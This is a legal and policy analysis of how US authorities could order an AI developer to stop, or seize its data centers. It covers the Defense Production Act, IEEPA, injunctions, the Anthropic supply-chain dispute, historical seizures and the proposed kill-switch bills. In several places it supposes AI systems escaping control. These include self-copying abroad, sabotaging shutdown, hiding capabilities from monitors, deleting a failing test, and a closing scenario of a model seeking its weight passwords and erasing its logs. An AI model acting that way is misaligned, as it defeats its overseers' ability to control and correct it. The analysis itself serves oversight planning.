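| Supply-chain risk designation | An agency head finds a risk of sabotage or manipulation | Government buyers and their contractors | Loss of government contracts | Only for government work |
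| Court injunction | The Justice Department shows a probable violation of law and serious harm | The defendant and anyone knowingly helping it | Fines or jail until the defendant complies | Yes, if a judge agrees |

### Orders under the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 1950 to supply the Korean War. It let the power to requisition property expire three years later, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The strongest remaining powers are in Title I. A priority order puts a government contract ahead of a company's other work, and agencies use these orders routinely, including for software. The president can also "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as he thinks necessary for the national defense. Congress has defined national defense to include protecting critical infrastructure.

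A priority order could stop a developer only by taking the computing capacity it uses. If the government placed a top-priority order with Oracle for every chip at Abilene, OpenAI's work there would have to wait. But the government would have to pay, probably hundreds of millions of dollars a month. It would also need some defense use for the chips, because a court might treat the order as a sham if they then sat idle.

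Allocation comes closer to a power to stop a developer's work. Under Commerce Department regulations, an allocation directive can require a company to stop or reduce production of an item, or forbid it to use one. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) suggest two ways to apply allocation to AI. The government could reserve scarce chips for companies that met its licensing requirements, or order companies that didn't meet them to put other work ahead of dangerous models. They call this an "unprecedentedly aggressive" use of Title I and think it unlikely.

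The government has barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, when it rationed aluminum and copper, according to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026). In April 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it to stop companies from exporting certain masks and gloves without its approval. That order was a prohibition, but its purpose was to increase the domestic supply.

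A developer would have good arguments against a similar order. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must find that a material is scarce and essential to the national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without badly disrupting the civilian market. AI chips might well meet this test, but it is meant for shortages, and officials trying to stop a dangerous system would be worried about safety.

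Critics of President Biden's AI order, which based its reporting requirement on the DPA, objected that the law is about production, not restriction. Recent practice supports them. In October 2026, the Trump administration put $42 million of DPA money toward a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). Bullock and colleagues reply that safety testing is as much a part of manufacturing as any other step. That is a reasonable defense of the reporting requirement, but halting a developer's work would go much further than asking for test results.

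The maximum fine under the Defense Production Act is too small to matter to a frontier developer. Executives would worry more about prison, and the Act also lets the government ask a court to order compliance.

Two other DPA powers might be more useful early on. The government can demand information by regulation or subpoena, which could help officials find out what a developer is training and where. It can also approve voluntary agreements among companies and protect the participants from antitrust suits. Bullock and colleagues suggest that AI companies could use such an agreement to pause training or limit the size of their training runs, though it would not bind a developer that refused to join.

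Most of the DPA, including Title I, is due to expire on December 11, 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) postponed the expiry from September 30 as part of a stopgap funding measure, which became law on September 2, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Congress had not passed another stopgap by November 30, though senators expected one lasting until February or March, according to Trapnell's *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (2026).

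The DPA last lapsed in October and November 2025. During a lapse, companies must still carry out existing contracts, as the law firm Haynes Boone explains, but the government cannot issue new Title I orders. The power to approve voluntary agreements does not expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). A pending House bill would renew the rest for five years but limit Title I to declared emergencies.

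### Foreign threats and the emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is the basis of most US sanctions. The president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. He can then block or prohibit dealings in any property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. President Trump used the statute for his 2021 order on identifying foreign cloud customers.

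IEEPA clearly lets the government order a company to stop an activity. In 2024 the Commerce Department used it to ban Kaspersky, a Russian company, from selling antivirus software in the United States and from updating copies already in use. IEEPA can also reach American organizations. In December 2001 the Treasury froze the assets of the Holy Land Foundation, a Texas charity it linked to Hamas, and an appeals court upheld the freeze. A similar freeze on an AI developer would make it illegal for cloud providers, landlords and power companies to keep serving it. The Treasury can impose a freeze without warning, which makes it one of the fastest powers available.

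The president could easily find a foreign interest in a developer's property, because most large developers have foreign investors or customers. SoftBank, for example, one of OpenAI's partners in Stargate, is Japanese. Showing a foreign threat would be harder. The president could make a plausible case if an AI system had copied itself to servers abroad and was attacking American hospitals from there, or if foreign spies had stolen a model. But if an American developer lost control of its own system in Texas, the threat would be domestic, at least until the system spread. Judges rarely question a president's claim that an emergency exists, but they might well question whether that emergency came from abroad.

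In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided in February 2026, the Supreme Court held that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs, which the government had based on the president's power to "regulate" imports. An order to stop using a model would have a stronger legal basis in one respect, because the statute does let the president prohibit transactions. But Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, notes that the Court used the major questions doctrine, under which judges doubt claims of vast power based on ambiguous wording. Using a foreign-sanctions law to regulate the American AI industry would raise the same doubt.

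IEEPA also does not let the president regulate "informational materials," such as books and films. In 2020, federal judges blocked Trump's attempt to ban the video app TikTok partly for this reason. A developer would surely argue that the exception covers the text its models produce, and perhaps the weights. The argument would be weaker for a system breaking into computers than for one only answering questions.

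### Closing a network under section 706

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, which lawyers often call section 606 after its number in the US Code, lets the president close some communications equipment or put it under government control. Bullock and colleagues list it as a power to seize or shut down electronic devices, possibly including computers and servers. They think the government is unlikely to use it.

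The section's radio provision applies in any proclaimed national emergency. It covers radio stations and devices that emit electromagnetic radiation, which all computers do to some extent. But the devices must also be suitable as navigational aids at a distance of more than five miles. Congress wanted to stop enemy aircraft from navigating by American signals, and a court is very unlikely to apply those words to a rack of Nvidia chips.

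A separate part lets the president close "any facility or station for wire communication," which fits the fiber-optic cables at a data center much better, but the president must first proclaim a war, or a threat of war, involving the United States. That might be possible if a foreign government were using the AI system, but probably not if an American company had lost control of it by accident.

Closing the cables would cut off a model's users and prevent it from copying itself elsewhere over those lines, but it would not stop the computers. A training run could continue if the data was already in the building, because it uses the network inside. No president has used section 706 against an internet service, so the first attempt would raise several legal questions at once, probably during the emergency.

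### Asking a judge for an injunction

An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. In an emergency, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, sometimes without hearing the other side. In federal court, an order issued without notice lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can normally extend it once for the same period. A company that disobeys is in contempt of court. The judge can impose fines that rise every day and jail executives until they comply, so contempt is a more serious threat than the DPA's $10,000 fine.

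The Justice Department needs a legal basis to seek an injunction, and no general federal law forbids running a dangerous AI system. If the system were committing fraud or intercepting private messages, existing statutes would let the department seek one. The department used these statutes in April 2011 against Coreflood, a program that criminals had installed on large numbers of computers to steal banking details. A federal court let the government run substitute control servers, which sent the program a command to stop whenever an infected machine in the United States made contact. Coreflood is a useful precedent for stopping software on computers whose owners have done nothing wrong, but the method worked only because the program regularly contacted a server for instructions, which an AI system that had escaped control might not do.

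Without a suitable statute, the department could argue that the system threatened the public or interstate commerce. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *In re Debs* (1895), when it upheld an injunction against the leaders of a rail strike that had stopped trains and mail. Modern judges are more reluctant to let the government create new legal duties in this way. They would also want evidence that serious harm was likely, which could be hard to provide if the danger lay in what a model might do later.

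An order against publishing a model's weights would raise free-speech objections too. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 a judge did stop a magazine from printing a description of how a hydrogen bomb works, but in that case the government could point to a statute restricting nuclear secrets.

### Designating a developer as a supply-chain risk

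Two statutes let the Defense Department exclude a supplier whose products might allow sabotage or spying. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code covers the risk that an adversary might tamper with the department's sensitive computer systems. Section 4713 of title 41, a 2018 law, applies across the government and covers tampering by any person. Agencies have rarely used it, according to the law blog Notice & Comment.

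A designation lets officials remove a product from government systems and keep it out of contractors' government work, but the developer can still train models and sell them to everyone else. It would be a serious threat only if the developer depended on government business or the government could extend the ban to the developer's suppliers. In 2026 the Defense Department tried to extend such a ban to Anthropic's suppliers.

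### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these terms and could not directly see how the department used the model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

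In the fall of 2025 the department asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from other agencies and defense contractors, or might instead use the DPA to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

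Whether the DPA allowed this depended on what counted as a new product. Rozenshtein wrote at the time that the government could argue that Claude without the restrictions was the same model on different terms. Anthropic could reply that it sold no such product to anyone, and Commerce's regulations normally let a company reject a priority order for something it does not supply. Rozenshtein thought the DPA's broad wording on allocation slightly favored the government. He thought an order to retrain Claude without its safety training would be harder to defend, and compared it to the FBI's failed 2016 attempt to make Apple write software to unlock an iPhone. Since a willful refusal would be a crime, he expected Anthropic to comply under protest and ask a court for a restraining order within days.

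The department never tested the argument. Amodei refused on February 26, saying the company could not "in good conscience" agree. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no defense contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

Anthropic's main cloud suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, are all defense contractors. Taken literally, Hegseth's announcement would have made them choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. This was the only part of the dispute that could have cut off the company's compute, and it required no new technology or order to a data center. If the announcement had held up, the Pentagon would have had a way to shut down almost any American developer.

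The formal designation was narrower. It kept contractors from using Anthropic's models on defense contracts, according to MeriTalk, which covers government technology. It still let them sell chips and cloud services to the company. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an article on the later appeals ruling from the news site Bot Mutiny, reports that Hegseth signed the designation on March 3 and that the department's chief information officer ordered staff on March 6 to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

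### Two courts disagree

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9. One went straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, as Congress requires for challenges under the 2018 law. The other went to a district court in California, where Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on March 26 and temporarily blocked the government's broader measures, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026).

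The appeals court was less sympathetic and declined on April 8 to suspend the designation during the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But it agreed to hear the case quickly.

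In her final ruling on August 27, Judge Lin decided most of the claims in Anthropic's favor. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply-chain risk under section 3252, and that Hegseth had no authority to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with it.

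The government had little evidence. Its only written justification was a four-page memo, which officials produced after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The memo relied on the claim that Anthropic could secretly access Claude after delivery, which the government largely abandoned in court. The government's conduct also weakened its case. Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude only days before declaring the company a danger, and his department kept negotiating afterwards, telling Anthropic that "we are very close here."

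On September 25 the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for finding a national-security risk, and that weighing the risks of new technology was part of the secretary's job. The courts disagreed partly because the 2018 law, unlike the other statute, does not require the threat to come from an adversary. Judge Lin also examined the government's motives much more skeptically than the appeals court did.

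CCIA, a technology trade association, argued in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of where they stand. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree to do so, because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under the 2018 law stands.

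### Speed, deference and the missing stop order

The government moved from ultimatum to ban in three days and to a formal designation in about a week. The appeals court did not rule until 200 days after Anthropic sued. In an emergency, a judge's first decision on whether to pause the government's action matters more than the final ruling. The designation stayed in force for the whole case because the appeals court would not suspend it. Even the measures that Judge Lin blocked had been in place for 27 days. If officials had used those days to stop a dangerous system, they might have had time to examine it and find its copies, whatever the court decided later.

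The appeals court's deference and some of Judge Lin's reasoning would probably help a government trying to stop a runaway project. Judge Lin objected to the lack of a hearing partly because the government had shown no urgency, and officials could easily show urgency if an AI system were attacking hospitals. They would still need to write down their reasons before acting and behave as though they believed them. But the appeals court's deference could also protect an official who called a developer dangerous in order to punish it.

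But the appeals court was deciding what the military could buy. Judges have long given the government wide freedom to choose its suppliers, and even Judge Lin accepted that the department could use whichever AI company it liked. Courts would look much more closely at an order to shut down a private company's whole business. The panel also relied on the country being at war, which might not be true next time.

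The Pentagon wanted Claude with fewer restrictions and threatened to compel Anthropic to supply it. It never tried to stop Anthropic from training or running a model, and the company kept its chips and most of its customers. The order that took two of Anthropic's models offline in June 2026 was an export control. A developer ordered to halt all its work would have far more at stake than a $200 million contract, so it would almost certainly sue. A judge might then have a day or two to decide whether the system was as dangerous as officials said, with the developer's own engineers as the best-informed witnesses.

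## Can a government seize a data center and run it or shut it down?

If a developer ignored an order to stop, officials could send people to its data centers to switch off the machines, but they would need a law that let them enter. "Seizure" can mean taking equipment in a criminal case, temporarily occupying a site, forcing the owner to sell it, or taking over the company that uses it, and US law treats these acts very differently.

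| Form of seizure | What the government gets | What it needs | What it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warrant or forfeiture | Particular machines and data | Evidence linking them to a crime | Usually nothing |
| Temporary occupation | Control of a site for weeks or months | A statute, usually one about war or defense supplies | Rent |
| Compulsory purchase | Ownership of the land, buildings or equipment | Authority and money from Congress | Market value |
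| Takeover of the company | Its software, model weights, contracts and debts | Almost certainly a new act of Congress | Market value of the shares |

### Taking machines in a criminal case

A federal judge can issue a search warrant within hours, without hearing from the owner. Investigators must show probable cause to believe that evidence of a crime, or equipment used to commit one, is at a particular place. In June 2011, FBI agents took three racks of servers from a data center in Reston, Virginia. They were interested in one customer of a hosting company, but the seizure also took several unrelated websites offline.

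Forfeiture lets the government keep property permanently. Federal law allows it for equipment used in computer crimes, among other things, but an owner who knew nothing about the crime can usually get the property back. Oracle owns the chips at Abilene, so it could probably recover them if someone else had used them in a crime without its knowledge.

A warrant would work best against an AI system that was already hacking into hospitals' computers. If a developer was only training a model that officials feared, there might be no crime to investigate. The warrant must also describe what agents may take, and a judge might doubt that they needed to seize hundreds of thousands of chips when a copy of the records would be enough.

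### Occupying a plant that refuses a defense order

Title II of the original Defense Production Act gave the president the much broader power to requisition materials, property and facilities for the national defense, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Production Act*. Title II lapsed on June 30, 1953, according to testimony from the Congressional Research Service (2025). Press (2026) writes in *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes* that Congress formally repealed it in 2009.

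A narrower power from 1948 is still in force under *Utilization of industry*, section 3816 of title 50 of the U.S. Code. The president can order articles or materials that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces, and the company must put that order ahead of its other work. If it refuses or fails to deliver, the government can immediately take possession of the plant and operate it, paying a fair rent. Executives who willfully refuse risk three years in prison.

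The seizure statute would be a poor tool for stopping an AI project. A developer could argue that computing is a service rather than an article or material. It could also prevent the seizure by filling the order. Any order above $25 million, the price Anthropic pays SpaceX for about 15 hours of computing capacity, has to wait for 60 days of a congressional session, during which either house can object. Even after a lawful seizure, the statute lets the government run the plant to produce what it ordered, but has no provision for closing it.

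Section 4882 of title 10 of the U.S. Code (*Industrial mobilization*) has no 60-day wait. But it applies only in wartime or when war is imminent, and only to plants that make, or could readily make, arms or other necessary military supplies. It too requires the company to refuse an order first.

Congress has given the president a simpler power over hydroelectric dams. Under the U.S. Code's *Temporary use by Government of project works for national safety* (2015), he can take possession of a federally licensed project by written order when he believes the safety of the United States demands it. That test would suit a runaway AI project well, but data centers do not need this kind of federal license.

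### Truman and the steel mills

President Truman tried to seize an industry without relying on any statute. During the Korean War, the steelworkers' union called a nationwide strike to begin at 12:01 a.m. on April 9, 1952. A few hours before the strike was due to start, Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to stay on as operating managers for the United States. The companies obeyed under protest and sued.

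A district judge blocked Truman's seizure of the steel mills on April 30, but an appeals court suspended the injunction the same day. The Supreme Court took the case on May 3, heard it on May 12, and ruled 6–3 against the government on June 2 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither allowed this seizure. Truman returned the mills that day, and the steelworkers began a 53-day strike.

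The government had therefore held the mills for 55 days without legal authority. It had argued that the courts did not need to intervene because the owners could claim money later. The justices doubted that owners could recover compensation for an unlawful seizure, and thought the damage would be hard to measure. A developer could cite the same reasons to get its data center back quickly.

Title II was still in force in 1952, but the government called the relevant part "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. Reviving it today would not help much in an emergency unless Congress also simplified the procedure.

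Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion in the steel seizure case has become the usual test of presidential power. The president's authority is strongest when Congress has authorized an action and weakest when he acts against its will. If Congress has been silent, his authority is uncertain and may depend on events. Jackson thought the steel seizure belonged in the weakest category because Congress had already set other rules for taking private property.

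A president who seized an AI site could argue that Congress had never considered the question. The developer would reply that Congress had repealed the general requisition power and kept only narrow ones, whose conditions the president had not met. The developer's argument seems stronger, but Justice Felix Frankfurter declined to say whether a president could make a short seizure that ended automatically unless Congress approved it. In a real emergency, an order that expired after ten days would probably have a better chance of being upheld than Truman's open-ended one.

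### Wartime seizures that lasted

Presidents have had much more success seizing property when Congress authorized it. Frankfurter counted at least 16 times since 1916 that Congress had allowed the seizure of production, transport, communications or storage facilities, always with limits. President Wilson seized eleven industrial facilities during the First World War and claimed authority from Congress each time. President Roosevelt made twelve seizures before June 1943, when Congress gave him broader power to take plants during labor disputes. Only three of the twelve had neither a statute nor a declared war to support them.

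On May 1, 1943, President Roosevelt ordered the Interior Secretary to seize coal mines where a strike had begun or was threatened. The government made mine officials agree to act as its agents, flew the American flag at every mine and posted signs reading "United States Property." It kept the Pewee Coal Company's mine until October 12. In 1951 the U.S. Supreme Court held that this was a taking, so the government owed compensation. Pewee had lost $36,128.96 while the government held the mine but received only $2,241.26, the part of the loss caused by the government's decisions.

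The government took the same mine twice more before the war ended. These seizures changed who was legally in charge much more than who did the work. A later case, *Pewee Coal Co. v. United States*, describes them as possession "in a technical sense," with an operating manager appointed for each mine.

That arrangement depends on managers willing to carry on. In April 1944, the government took over the Chicago operations of Montgomery Ward, a retailer that had defied a wartime labor order. When its chairman, Sewell Avery, refused to leave his office, two soldiers carried him out. Removing an uncooperative AI executive would be just as easy, but soldiers could not make him explain how the computers work.

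### Closing the gold mines without entering them

The best American precedent for stopping a whole industry is the War Production Board's order of October 8, 1942, which required nonessential gold mines to close but did not seize them. The board hoped their skilled miners would move to mining copper and other metals the military needed. The mines had seven days to stop breaking new ore and 60 days to end everything except basic maintenance. The order exempted small mines and lasted until June 30, 1945.

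The mine owners sued for compensation, and the government estimated that losing could cost it $30 million to $60 million. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the government owed nothing because it had only told the owners to stop mining, and had not occupied or used the mines or taken possession of their equipment.

The order relied partly on the Second War Powers Act of 1942, which the Congressional Research Service lists among the models for the Defense Production Act. This history supports the argument that the president can stop an AI developer by using the surviving power to allocate materials and facilities. But the War Production Board was dealing with a wartime shortage of miners and equipment. Officials who closed a data center because its AI system was dangerous would have to persuade a court to extend the precedent.

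A developer would also have newer arguments for compensation. The Supreme Court has held since 1984 that trade secrets can be private property, and developers protect their model weights mainly as trade secrets. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explains that a rule can count as a taking if it destroys all of a property's economic value, and sometimes even if it destroys only part of that value. However, courts may excuse the government from paying when it takes property in an emergency. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the owners of oil depots in Manila received no compensation for facilities the US Army destroyed to keep the Japanese from using them.

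### Buying a site by force, and what Abilene would cost

Eminent domain is the government's power to take private property for public use if it pays just compensation. The federal government can use it for almost any public purpose, but officials need authority and money from Congress. Once they have both, they can move quickly. On June 8, 1942, the government asked a court for temporary use of warehouse space that General Motors was leasing. The court granted immediate possession that day, and the space was ready for government use by June 19, according to the U.S. Supreme Court. In 1945, the Supreme Court was still considering how much compensation the government owed.

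Most current disputes over eminent domain and data centers are about companies that want land for power lines. A legal scholar writing in Fortune (2026) asks whether a line built to serve one private data center counts as a public use. A government that took a data center to protect the public would have an easier time showing public use.

Compensation depends on the property's market value, but cost is a reasonable guide for a new site. If the government occupied Abilene temporarily, it would owe a fair rent. Spread over four years, the site's $31.2 billion cost comes to about $650 million a month. A 10% annual return on the owners' original investment would add $260 million, for a total of $910 million a month.

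| What the government does at Abilene | Rough compensation |
|---|---|
| Orders it to stop without taking possession | Possibly nothing |
| Occupies it for a week | $150 million to $210 million |
| Occupies it for a month | $650 million to $910 million |
| Occupies it for six months | $3.9 billion to $5.5 billion |
| Buys it new | About $31 billion |
| Buys it a year later | About $23 billion |

These figures could be well off. Buildings and power equipment last much longer than four years, while a chip shortage could push the market rent above what the owners need to cover their costs. The government would not save money by leaving the computers switched off, because courts normally base compensation on what the owner lost.

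Most of the compensation for a seizure would go to the owners of the chips, buildings and land. OpenAI might get little for losing its supply of compute. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government requisitioned a steelmaker's output, and a customer lost a valuable contract to buy some of it. The Supreme Court ruled that the government owed the customer nothing because it had taken the steel, not the contract.

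A month's rent is a small sum for the federal government, and officials who believed a system was about to cause a catastrophe would not hesitate to pay it. The cost would matter more if the government had to hold many sites for a year.

### Stopping the machines and keeping them running

Once federal agents control a building, shutting down the computers is mostly electrical work. Staff who know the site would make this safer and faster, but outside electricians could do it without passwords. Guards could then keep the owner from turning the power back on.

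Investigators who want evidence need more help. Cutting the power erases the chips' working memory, which may contain the best record of what the system was doing, and the weights and logs on the disks may be encrypted with keys that the developer keeps elsewhere. Officials therefore have a reason to disconnect the site's network first and leave the machines running while they copy what they can, provided they are sure the system can't get out another way.

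Running the site for its original purpose is much harder. The government would need administrator logins, encryption keys, and the software that divides a job among the chips. It would also need people who could repair that software, and suppliers willing to keep sending parts, gas and electricity. Large training jobs are interrupted often. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips in 2024, the training had an unplanned interruption about every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a job using 400,000 chips would have one about every eight minutes.

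Officials could ask the existing staff to stay, as they did in the coal mines and steel mills. But employees can resign, and the Thirteenth Amendment's ban on involuntary servitude prevents the government from forcing them to work. A few angry engineers could also do a lot of damage before leaving.

The government has some relevant experience. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* points to the national, regional and state supercomputing centers in the United States, and to public AI labs in Switzerland, Spain and Singapore. Experts from these centers and labs could probably turn a seized data center into a useful computer by erasing its machines and installing their own software, but this would not give them OpenAI's training run.

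Another developer might get the site working sooner. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard estimated that repurposing existing capacity could take weeks, drawing on a few years of technical work at a frontier developer. That assumes the new developer can make the equipment work, and handing over the site would give the chips to a competitor that might be just as dangerous.

### Taking over the company

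Nationalization, or state ownership of a company, would give officials legal control of the weights, the software and every contract at once. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes formal seizure as the most extreme of a range of controls and predicts that the US government will rely on milder ones for as long as it can. A takeover would raise questions about compensation, liability, intellectual property and constitutional law that officials could not settle quickly.

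Some supporters of nationalization want to avoid paying for it. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, would give the owners "$20 and bus fare." Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed taking half of AI companies through what he calls a one-time 50 percent tax, partly to give the government control. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, argues that courts should treat this as an expropriation. The Constitution requires just compensation, so a cheap nationalization is realistic only if the company has already lost most of its value.

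The government could also buy shares from willing owners. It has recently bought stakes in several companies, including 15% of the mining company MP Materials for $400 million. Press argues that the Defense Department probably had no legal authority for its purchases. A minority stake would not normally let officials halt a training run, but special voting rights might. In 2025 the government obtained a "golden share" in U.S. Steel that lets it veto certain decisions, such as moving production abroad. A similar share in an AI developer could include a right to stop training, if the company agreed in advance.

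The main practical objection to nationalization is that the company might soon lose its value after the government takes it over. According to jhallard, a developer's lead depends on researchers who know things nobody has written down. Many of them are already rich and care about the company's mission, so they can easily leave. In jhallard's scenario, government pressure first slows the staff's work, and then a few senior people resign. The remaining teams have to reorganize, the models fall behind, and customers and investors leave too.

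Automation weakens this argument, as jhallard acknowledges. If AI systems do more of the research, a developer will depend on fewer people, and a government could replace the executives and keep much of the company's ability. Nobody knows how few people will remain essential, but developers are working hard to reduce the number.

The loss of staff is a much weaker objection if the government wants to stop the project rather than run it. The government then needs only enough help to find every copy of the system and make sure that nobody restarts it, and a few engineers with the right records might be enough for that. It doesn't need researchers to work late or customers to renew their contracts, and a company that falls behind is less dangerous than one that keeps improving.

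Researchers who leave a seized developer take their knowledge with them. If the government left competitors alone, the people who had built the dangerous system could be working for one of them within weeks, because California generally doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. The same team could then build a similar system on another company's chips, even if the government held the seized ones for years.

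## What would the proposed AI shutdown laws add?

No existing US law clearly lets an official order a developer to stop because its AI system is dangerous. On July 23, 2026, House members introduced two bills that would create such a power. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after an AI system had misbehaved in certain ways. Section 8 of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model before it did any harm.

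| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, section 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence | Commerce Secretary, after consulting a new Under Secretary for AI Security |
| Which systems | Those that took more than $100 million of computing to develop | Those that took more than 10^26 operations to train |
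| Which companies | Those that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it the year before | Any that has trained such a model or started to |
| Trigger | A "covered incident" has occurred | An imminent catastrophic risk, with or without an incident |
| What the order can stop | Running the system and giving users access | Training, internal use or release |
| How long it lasts | No limit | Up to 45 days at first, then renewable periods of 90 days |
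| Penalty for defying it | Up to $20 million a day | Up to $10 million a day for each violation, and up to 10 years in prison if willful |

The Kill Switch Act would also make developers prepare to comply with orders. Homeland Security would have 90 days from enactment to write rules requiring them to keep the technical means to stop a system from answering requests, cut off its users and shut it down. The sponsors' announcement, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), also lists the ability to slow a system down, which the bill leaves for the department to consider. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act does not require this preparation, so a developer could receive an order under that section without having worked out how to comply.

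### What would trigger an order

The Kill Switch Act lists four kinds of covered incident:

- Something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

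Only one of these requires any harm. Read literally, the last could cover a coding assistant that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program, which is a familiar fault, not an emergency. A secretary could probably find a covered incident at any large developer in most weeks. The response must be proportionate, but the bill doesn't otherwise limit the power to serious cases.

None of the four counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing." Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system, or tempting it to misbehave, to find its faults. Developers would have less reason to test their models if every alarming result could bring a shutdown order.

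The FRONTIER Act has a much higher threshold. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving help with a weapon of mass destruction or a cyberweapon that is not publicly available, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The risk is imminent if it is "present or impending."

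### Forty-five days before a court can step in

A FRONTIER Act order takes effect as soon as officials serve it on the developer. The secretary can start with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination and no technical assessment. Normally the developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the secretary can skip this step by explaining in writing why the danger leaves no time for it.

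The developer then has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and Commerce must decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that comes sooner. A developer that asked for a hearing on the first day could therefore force Commerce to finish its case within 37 days. To continue the suspension, the secretary must replace the provisional order with a final one, backed by a written finding that sets out the facts, and cannot issue another provisional order on the same facts.

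Until there is a final order, a court can suspend the provisional one only on a claim that section 8 or the secretary's authority is unconstitutional. Once the order is final, a developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington. For comparison, Judge Lin blocked most of the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic 17 days after the company sued. If a system were escaping, these weeks of protection would be among the most useful parts of the bill, because officials could examine the model and look for copies without having to win a lawsuit at the same time.

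Under the Kill Switch Act, a developer would have 48 hours to ask Homeland Security to reconsider an order, and would have to obey it in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The developer could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington, and nothing in the bill stops that court from suspending the order right away.

The FRONTIER Act would also reach some of a developer's suppliers. An order would bind anyone who knows about it and acts "in concert or participation" with the developer in the suspended work. At Abilene, Oracle could hardly keep running OpenAI's training job after officials had shown it the order. It is less clear whether the order would bind the utility, because selling electricity to a campus may not count as taking part in training. The order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained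 largely on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid it by slightly changing the model and renaming it.

### A model that tries to escape during training

Suppose a developer is training a new model on 100,000 H100 chips. In the third week, engineers find that the model has been searching for the passwords that protect its weights and deleting the records of its searches. The model has not escaped, nobody has been hurt, and no customer has used it.

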